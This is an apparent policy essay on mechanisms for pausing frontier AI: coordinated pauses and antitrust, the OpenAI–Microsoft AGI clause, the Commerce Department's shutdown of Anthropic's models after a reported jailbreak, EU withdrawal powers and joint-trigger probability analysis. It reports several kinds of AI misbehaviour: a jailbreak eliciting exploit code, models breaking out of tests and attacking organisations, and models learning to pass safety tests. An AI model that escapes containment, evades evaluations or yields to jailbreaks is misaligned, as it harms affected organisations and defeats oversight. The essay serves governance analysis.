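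Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July petition that urged Washington to support an international framework capable of slowing AI development. The petition shows that support for a slowdown extends well beyond a few executives, but it did not commit the signatories' employers to anything.

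Amodei took up the petition's phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones.

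Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not require one. For example, evaluators inside several companies could confirm that all of them had stopped a certain kind of training. Anthropic's conditional promise depends on such evidence.

Amodei also explained why a slowdown made sense in 2026 but not in 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause. The models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study and correct it. On this view, a pause is worth little unless the developer has safety work ready to do during it.

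Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. He gave no date or speed for a slowdown in his reply. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also sympathized with slowing down but had doubts about acting alone. Semafor had reported in February that both Hassabis and Amodei thought no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

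David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Each company can do so on its own, as the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic show. But a company that would accept a long pause only if its rivals did too needs an agreement.

The White House brokered an agreement on September 29 that executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a board committee. None of these layers obliges a company to pause. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

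In November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and the pledge does not specify what evidence would be enough.

### The antitrust obstacle

Under American law, a single company may pause the release of its product for any reason, but competitors that agree to pause together may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors to limit output is a classic form of cartel.

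Good intentions are a limited defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be in a similar position, since their main complaint is that competition forces them to move too fast. They would have a stronger defence if they agreed on a shared safety test, because the law often allows competitors to set technical standards.

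In 2014, the antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that their statement does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of AI development or the timing of releases. A developer would therefore take much less legal risk by telling its rivals about a dangerous test result than by agreeing with them to stop training.

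Uncertainty about the boundary may also discourage harmless cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter companies from joint safety testing and information sharing, even when the benefits are clear.

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law for some safety discussions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption in October for a coordinated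 slowdown.

Ferguson's suspicion is more justified for regulation than for a pause. Expensive licensing rules could keep new companies out of the market, whereas a pause by the leaders would give smaller rivals time to catch up. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, has a stronger objection. He does not want a few companies with shared commercial interests to write the rules while protected by a waiver. They could, for instance, pause the kind of research a competitor does best.

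Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, was more welcoming. He suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and said that any frontier company with a concern "would get a meeting". But neither Woodward nor Ferguson said whether competitors may agree to develop AI more slowly.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a formal review of a planned agreement, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months, according to Just Security. A large training run can take about a month, so companies that wanted to stop one would need approval for their agreement well in advance.

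General guidance is also missing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and in February 2026 began an inquiry into replacing them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

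Favorable guidance would not eliminate the risk, because customers and state governments could still bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs can win triple damages. An act of Congress would protect the companies better, and antitrust law allows competitors to lobby for one together. They may also lobby for a law that slows every developer down, which would make an agreement among themselves unnecessary.

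### Coordinated Pausing

The proposal that one developer's failed test should pause its rivals comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their paper *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
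3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put safeguards in place.
5. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

A pause after a failed test can be limited to related AI work. If a model turned out to be dangerously good at designing viruses, for example, developers might stop training models on advanced biology but continue with other projects. A narrow pause disrupts less work and is easier to accept, though developers would have to agree on which projects were similar enough to stop.

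Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes the developers pause:

| Version | Why developers pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Agreement among developers | They have promised one another to pause | The promise may violate antitrust law |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests all their models, and they have agreed to pause if any model fails | The auditor needs access and independence, and the antitrust risk remains |
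| Legal requirement | The law requires tests and a pause | Legislators must act, and foreign developers may be out of reach |

Alaga and Schuett conclude that the idea is promising but faces practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law. The fourth version largely avoids the antitrust obstacle because the companies obey a law and do not need an agreement.

Developers should be more willing to test honestly under a coordinated pause than under a duty to pause alone, because a developer that fails a test falls less far behind if its rivals have to stop too. But it still loses sales and time, and the market leader usually has the most to lose. A developer could respond by testing late, choosing easy tests, or making little effort to find out what its model can do. These tactics are hard to detect from outside, because outsiders see the same passing result whether the model is safe or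 the test was weak.

A developer that is behind has the opposite temptation. Suppose a pause would cost it $200 million in delayed sales, but stopping the leader would be worth $500 million to it (both numbers are invented). It would then gain $300 million by failing a test, which it could do by deliberately training a model to do something dangerous.

The scheme could discourage such a false alarm by making the developer that failed the test pause longer than the others. If the extra time cost more than $300 million, the false alarm would no longer be profitable. But the same penalty would give honest developers another reason to avoid looking for danger. A shared auditor deals with both problems more directly if it chooses the tests and can check whether a failed model resembles anything the developer's rivals are building. Confirmation by a second body would help for the same reason.

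Developers have since adopted parts of the scheme. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies voluntarily committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. Each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. These commitments cover testing, pausing one's own work and some notification of rivals, but they do not oblige a company to stop because another company's model has failed.

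The Astra case shows how large that gap is. OpenAI tested the model, published its concern and paused some of its own work, much as the first steps of the scheme require. Amodei argued in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But Anthropic announced its training delay more than three months after OpenAI's warning about Astra, and chose the timing and length itself.

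### OpenAI's right to declare AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI trigger a limit on Microsoft's rights. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but not *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI.

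A declaration would have freed OpenAI from sharing its most valuable models but would not have paused anything, so the provision was in effect a partial exit clause. Its purpose was to keep the most powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit parent and out of reach of a commercial investor.

The same clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early. The definition was open to dispute, since people disagree about what counts as most valuable work and how well a system must perform it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which the technology had to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than general intelligence but is a poor measure of it, because a narrow product could be extremely profitable and a highly capable system might earn nothing if OpenAI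 never released it.

In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

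The panel protected Microsoft more from a premature declaration than from a missed one. Under the announced terms, the process began only when OpenAI made a declaration, so the panel could not start it if OpenAI chose to stay silent, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators.

The clause lost its most important effects in April 2026, when the companies amended the contract again. OpenAI's payments will now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how far its technology advances. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Declaring AGI would no longer end the payments or the licence, and OpenAI never declared it while doing so would have ended either.

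Fixed dates suit a commercial contract, because both sides can plan around them and neither has to prove what a model can do. They would work less well for a safety pause, since nobody knows when a model will become dangerous.

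## Shutdown orders by a single official

A company's leaders can pause its own work, and a government can also shut down a model against the company's wishes. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, the company switched both off for all users worldwide. The public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1.

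### From complaint to shutdown in a day

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

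That account comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which also gives most of the sequence that followed, in Eastern time:

- **Thursday evening, June 11:** Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tells officials that its researchers have found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also call officials that evening or the next morning.
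- **Friday morning:** Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success.
- **1 p.m.:** Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. According to a source at the company, they cite a national security threat but give no details.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Lutnick's letter arrives.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lose access to Fable.

Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence from his department. The order applied "until further notice", and he threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* adds that he did not mention cybersecurity.

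The order led to a worldwide shutdown because it restricted access by nationality, and an internet address shows only roughly where a user is. If Anthropic had blocked every user outside the United States, it would still have broken the order whenever a foreign student in Boston asked Fable a question. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the company cut off all users. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped to fix the problem.

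Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using the models and training new ones. Export law restricts who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, giving the government's side, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic had treated Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so a way past Fable's safeguards might have given anyone the same abilities.

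Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the exploit code. Those models included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so the order did not deny foreigners the ability Amazon had demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

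Anthropic's tests show that the report revealed no ability unique to Mythos, but they do not rule out that someone could have extended the technique to something worse. Officials had a day to judge that risk, so a brief restriction might have been reasonable. But Anthropic had already told officials on the Friday that other models could do the same, and it repeated this publicly that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. No procedure required anyone independent to check this claim before the order took effect.

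Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this kind of assessment. According to Anthropic, the centre has since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts came to rate the original safeguards more highly than the order implied.

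### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a regulation. Kessler testified that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve these letters and did not review this one.

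Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's order covered people from every foreign country, including American allies.

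More basically, it is unclear whether using a model counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, the numbers that make up the model. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

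The government could reply that a foreign developer can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. The deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a narrower argument that some answers, such as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks, might themselves be controlled technology. That might justify blocking those answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

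### One company and no stated standard

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and in early March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Many observers therefore suspected that the government was punishing the company.

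The official explanation was that no other model had reached Mythos's level. This gained some support when the White House later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI agreed but objected to making the practice permanent. The administration therefore acted on some version of the same concern with a company it had no such quarrel with, although it made a request instead of issuing an order.

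The government had published no standard, so nobody outside it could tell whether it had treated the two companies equally. Two Democratic and two Republican House members raised this with Lutnick in a June 18 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by the same test, and who would decide when access could resume.

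Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. A rule applied to all models probably would have that effect, but the government could have written a rule limited to models with exceptional hacking abilities, which would affect far fewer releases.

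### How access returned

Lutnick made each decision to relax the order. On June 26 he exempted an approved list of Mythos users, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable stayed off, but on June 30 Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that neither model still needed a licence. Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5* reports that Brown had taken over the negotiations from Amodei, whom the administration disliked.

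By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests about ordinary programming more often. It had also made other promises to the government, including early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff and computing power for official testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

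Most of these promises go far beyond repairing one flaw, though some extended earlier cooperation and they may well improve safety. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of June 26 mentioned both Anthropic's progress on safeguards and its commitment to work with the government on future releases. An official who can shut down a company's main product can use that power to bargain over other matters, much as a state could use a veto over its rivals' chips.

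The order also affects companies it was not addressed to. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary scheme under which developers may show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. One person familiar with the episode called the result a de facto licensing regime.

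### Effects on other countries

No foreign government had a say in the shutdown, although it cut off users everywhere. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the order still covered its foreign staff. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Those allies also waited longer than American organisations to regain access to Mythos, because the June 26 list allowed Anthropic to restore it only to organisations in the United States. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

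Some technology executives and investors worried that the order gave Chinese developers time to catch up, but eighteen days is too short to have narrowed the technical gap much. The effect on customers may last longer. A foreign bank or hospital now has reason to keep a second supplier, possibly a Chinese one whose weights it can download and run itself, because no American official could switch that model off.

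The episode shows that a state with leading AI companies may not need a treaty to stop a model used worldwide. Other members of an international agreement might welcome that in an emergency. But the same official could also cut off their services in a trade dispute, so before relying on American models they might ask for notice, or for an exemption for hospitals and cyber defence.

### The European Commission's power

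The European Union has a comparable power, but using it takes more steps. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The article's current text dates from July 27, 2026, and the power became enforceable on August 2.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three stages of enforcement. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first demand documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then request measures, the most severe of which is withdrawal. Before requesting measures, it may open a structured dialogue with the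 provider. The Commission can make promises from that dialogue legally binding and close the case.

Although the Commission's demand is called a "request", a provider that refuses it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must normally state its grounds and allow at least ten working days for a reply before it imposes a measure, though it can skip the hearing in urgent cases. EU courts can review the outcome.

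Ten working days would have covered most of the June shutdown. The obvious remedy is a temporary order before the hearing, and the Commission included one in a draft of its procedural rules. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the Act gave the Commission no such power over models and that the draft omitted the right to be heard. The final rules came into force on August 10. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists their subjects, such as access to models, written observations and access to the file, but does not mention temporary orders.

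So far the Commission has moved slowly. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken out of tests and attacked other organisations. OpenAI had disclosed the incidents in July. Formal investigations may open in December or January, according to Newsit, a Greek site that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Lutnick acted within a day of Amazon's call, whereas the Commission may take five months or more to open a case about a more serious event. The Commission has avoided a hasty shutdown, but a model that posed an immediate danger would have remained available during those months.

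### Testing before release

Amodei proposed giving the government power to stop models only days before Lutnick used such a power against Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which need testing and approval before they carry passengers. An independent evaluator would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release.

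Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework published the same month. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That training threshold is ten times the one at which the MIRI draft would prohibit a training run.

The framework offers legislators several ways to limit the agency's power. The strictest combination would work as follows:

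1. The agency may act only on a listed violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
2. It must ask a court for a remedy. It can seek a fine, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.
3. If catastrophe is imminent, it may impose a temporary measure first, which lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.
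4. It must treat models with equal capabilities equally, and developers can appeal quickly.

Under these rules, Amazon's report alone would not have justified a shutdown. The agency would have needed the evaluator to confirm a significant risk, and based on Anthropic's evidence, the evaluator would probably have declined. But the same rule could also stop the agency from acting on a real danger it had discovered, if the evaluator was slow, mistaken or too close to the developer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting its regulator's discretion. A safer version would let the agency impose a temporary measure on its own evidence, provided it went to court within days.

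### The World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations have long let one official, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), decide whether an outbreak is a *public health emergency of international concern*. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and the affected state, but neither has a veto.

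The WHO's emergency committee met on January 22 and 23, 2020, to discuss the new coronavirus in China and split almost evenly, with some members saying it was too early to decide. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited to declare an emergency until the committee favoured a declaration a week later. In the meantime, confirmed cases had risen from fewer than 600 to more than 7,800.

An independent panel later concluded that he could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also found that many governments did little during February, after the declaration. The declaration cannot compel governments to act, so an earlier one might have changed less than one would expect from the growth in cases. A week's delay would matter more if the official's decision itself switched off an AI system.

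Tedros, by contrast, declared an emergency during the mpox outbreak of 2022 without the committee's support, the first time a Director-General had done so. In June most of the committee had advised against a declaration, and he had agreed. When it met again on July 21, nine members were against and six in favour. He declared the emergency two days later. Reported cases had grown roughly fivefold in a month, to about 16,000 in 75 countries and territories.

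New cases began to fall worldwide within weeks, but vaccination and changes in behaviour were already under way, so the fall does not prove that he was right. The procedure let him act when the experts could not agree, and everyone could see that he had gone against the majority. He published his reasons, covering the factors the regulations required him to consider.

A similar committee for AI could meet by video within hours, and its members could test a reported jailbreak on several models. They would need security clearances and no financial ties to the developers, which would exclude many of the people who know the most. The MIRI draft also gives its Director-General emergency powers that last 30 days.

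### Limits on a lone official

The four arrangements constrain the decision-maker in different ways:

| | Lutnick's order | AI Act | Anthropic's framework, strictest version | WHO declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | European Commission | A court, at an agency's request | Director-General |
| Who must have a hearing first | Nobody | The provider, unless the case is urgent | The developer, except before a temporary measure | The committee and the affected state |
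| When it ends | When the department withdraws it | No fixed date | A temporary measure lapses unless a court upholds it | Recommendations lapse after three months unless renewed |
| Review by a court | Limited | EU courts | Yes, on a fast schedule | None |

Published criteria would have helped most in June, because the two sides disagreed about what kind of jailbreak justified a shutdown. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same, but probably high on the third, since it needed little more than a request to find and fix flaws. A government could adopt such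 a scale and publish its own threshold for action, since companies should not set that threshold themselves.

Requiring an official to state reasons is harder when the details would help attackers. The official could still give the full reasons to the company and a court, and publish a summary that identifies the danger and the evidence for it. With the full reasons, the company would know what it was supposed to fix, which Anthropic had to work out from conversations.

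If a shutdown order has an expiry date, the official must justify it again to keep it in force. Had Lutnick's order lasted 14 days, it would have expired on June 26. By then he had approved only the limited return of Mythos, so he would have had to defend keeping Fable off. An order must last long enough for a repair, or the company may wait for it to lapse instead.

Courts had little chance to review the order in June. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority. Legion had narrower arguments available because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge ruled on the order.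 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to avoid another fight with the government. Review works better if the official must seek a court's approval within a few days, because it then doesn't depend on the company's willingness to sue.

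## Joint and staged triggers

Commerce Secretary Lutnick could stop two AI models within a day because he needed nobody's agreement, but this also meant that nobody could correct him before the order took effect. A *joint trigger* works only if a set number of holders act together. A *staged trigger* lets one holder start a pause, but others must then confirm it or may cancel it, depending on the design. Both reduce *false alarms*, which are pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, but they can increase *missed alarms*, in which nobody stops a real danger.

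### How many holders should have to agree

Suppose five states or safety institutes can call for a pause. When there is no danger, each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. When there is one, each has an 80% chance of noticing it. If their errors are independent, the results depend on how many must agree:

| Holders who must agree | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real danger |
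|---|---|---|
| Any one | 22.6% | 99.97% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 73.7% |
| All five | Almost zero | 32.8% |

The general formula, for a rule that needs at least k of n holders, is:

P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here p is the chance that a given holder calls for a pause, which is 0.05 when there is no danger and 0.8 when there is. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n. If any one holder is enough, the formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − p)^n.

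Requiring a second holder to agree removes nine-tenths of the false alarms and lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point. Requiring a third holder removes most of the remaining false alarms but misses five more real dangers in every hundred. Requiring unanimity prevents almost no more false alarms and misses two out of three real dangers.

The best rule depends on how rare real dangers are and how harmful a missed danger is compared with a false alarm. If one case in a hundred is dangerous, requiring two of five holders to agree minimizes expected harm when a missed danger is between about 41 and 3,150 times as harmful as a false alarm. Any one holder should be able to act if the ratio is higher, and three should have to agree if it is somewhat lower. A government that shares MIRI's fear of extinction will therefore want a much easier trigger than one that expects, at worst,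 an expensive cyberattack, even if they agree on every probability.

False alarms also affect compliance, because developers who had been through a dozen needless pauses would probably look for ways around the next one. If one case in a hundred is dangerous, about 4% of pauses would be justified when any one of five holders can act, 31% when two must agree, and 89% when three must agree.

The same arithmetic applies to exits, which any one member can usually trigger alone. If each of 20 parties has a 2% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. Over five years it is 87%, so a treaty is likely to lose a member even if each government is very likely to stay.

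That matters less if the departing member has no chips. If only an American or Chinese exit would end the restraint, the risk of it ending is 4% a year. Exits also tend to cluster when members face the same threat, as they did in the landmine convention. If each member's odds of leaving stay the same, clustering makes it less likely that any member leaves in a given year, but more likely that several do.

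Requiring at least two parties to want to leave before either can do so would cut the yearly risk of an exit from 33% to 6%. States would be very unlikely to accept this rule, because it would make a decision about their supreme interests depend on another government's opinion. They might accept a joint rule under which one party's exit leaves the remaining members bound unless several of them agree that it has made the limits pointless.

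### The unilateralist's curse

Philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem with provisions that one party can trigger alone in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take a step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits decides for all of them. This can happen even if they are all careful and want the best for everyone.

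For example, suppose a pause would do more harm than good, and its true value is −1 on some scale. Each holder estimates that value with a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the pause is worthwhile. With five holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the effect, which they can do by discussing the decision, deferring to a vote, or demanding stronger evidence before acting alone. In the example, if each of the five acts only on an estimate above 0.83, rather than above zero, the chance of the harmful pause falls back to 16%. If the pause were worth +1, at least one of the five would still order it 98.5% of the time, whereas a lone holder who acts on any estimate above zero would order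 it only 84% of the time. Five cautious holders therefore do better than one, provided each knows how many others have the same power.

The reverse problem arises when one party can block a step the others want, as with the vetoes in the MIRI draft. If the United States and China each independently had a 20% chance of wrongly vetoing a necessary pause, there would be a 36% chance that at least one of them would do so.

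Similarly, in 1939 Leo Szilard asked his fellow nuclear physicists to withhold measurements that suggested a chain reaction was possible, because he feared Germany would use them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and that one group's decision ended the restraint of the others, including the physicists in New York who had held back and then published too.

### Two out of three

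Nuclear engineers have long had to guard against both missed and needless shutdowns. A reactor must shut down when, for example, its pressure is too high, but a needless shutdown is expensive and strains the equipment. Many reactors therefore measure the same quantity with three instruments and shut down when any two show a dangerous value.

Suppose a reactor has three instruments, and each independently has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real problem. If any one of them could shut the reactor down, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3%. If all three had to agree, the chance of missing a problem would be about 3%. If two had to agree, both chances would be about 0.03%, because one faulty instrument could not cause or prevent a shutdown by itself.

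The MIRI draft also has three main observers, because the United States and China each run their own verification alongside the technical body. The table uses the 5% and 80% from the earlier example for each observer, and assumes that a great power opposes any pause its own evidence does not support.

| Rule for pausing a run | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real danger |
|---|---|---|
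| The technical body alone | 5% | 80% |
| The technical body, unless either power vetoes (the MIRI draft) | 0.01% | 51.2% |
| The technical body and at least one power | 0.5% | 76.8% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 89.6% |

On these assumptions, the vetoes remove nearly all false alarms but miss almost half of the real dangers. The reactor rule would catch nine out of ten real dangers. It would also let China and the technical body together pause an American run. Washington would dislike that, but China could not do it alone, since the independent technical body would also have to see the danger.

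The arithmetic of joint triggers is less reliable for states than for measuring instruments. States have a stake in the outcome, and they lack the danger thresholds that engineers set for instruments in advance.

### Shared evidence

Five governments that read the same intelligence report may all make the same mistake, so their judgments aren't independent. Suppose half of each holder's false alarms come from a common source that misleads all five at once. The chance of a false alarm if three of the five must agree is then 2.5%, about twenty times the earlier figure. Requiring all five to agree can't bring it below 2.5%, because they all share the errors from the common source.

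Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several governments believed that it had biological weapons. American claims about mobile weapons laboratories came largely from one defector, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence had interviewed. Anyone who counted each government's belief as separate confirmation would have greatly overestimated the strength of the evidence.

Shared evidence can also hide a real danger. If every safety institute uses the same test, a model that has learned to pass it will get past all of them.

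A joint trigger should require different kinds of evidence, so that one error is less likely to satisfy every condition. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and ground radar never confirmed an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, an error that could not occur with radar.

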